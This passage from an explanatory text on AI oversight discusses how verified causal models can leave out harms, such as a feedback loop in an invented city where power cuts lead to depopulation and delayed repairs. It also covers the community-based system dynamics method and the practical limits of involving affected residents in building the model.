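Adding a variable for each patient multiplies the size of a ward model, so a hospital that receives 20 requests for new variables will have to refuse most of them or find a more compact way to represent them. Whoever chooses between the requests is again deciding which harms the model can represent.

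The panel's right to ask for a change is least useful when the model omits a causal arrow, such as the one from power cuts to hospital admissions. The panel can still write its rule and receive its certificate, so nothing prompts it to ask.

### Drawing the causal diagram with the people affected

In 2020, Donald Martin and colleagues proposed *community-based system dynamics*, a method that could help with missing arrows. System dynamics models how quantities build up, run down and affect one another through feedback. In the community-based version, people a machine-learning system would affect, including those whom developers usually leave out, help build the causal model while the developers are still deciding what problem to solve.

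In the invented city, residents of North might draw a causal loop that the grid's engineers had missed, because the residents live with its effects. Power cuts close shops, so some families move away. With fewer customers in the district, the power company puts off repairs there, and the cuts become more frequent. A model that treats each winter evening separately would not show this loop, however many variables it had for each evening.

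The residents could also be mistaken. Families may be leaving because of rents, and we can't find out from the diagram alone. Someone would have to test each arrow against data, and most people with the skills to do this are the experts whose choices the method is meant to challenge. A verifier also needs numbers, so after the workshop somebody must decide how many families leave for each day without power and which of the residents' arrows are too uncertain to keep.

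The organisers must also decide who belongs to the community. A workshop in North would not hear from South's residents, who might draw a diagram in which North's old wiring causes the cuts. Patients on breathing machines may be unable to attend a workshop in either place. For a controller that serves one city, the organisers could visit these patients at home. Knowing whom to invite is much harder when the same AI system will act in thousands of cities, or do work that nobody has yet thought of giving it.
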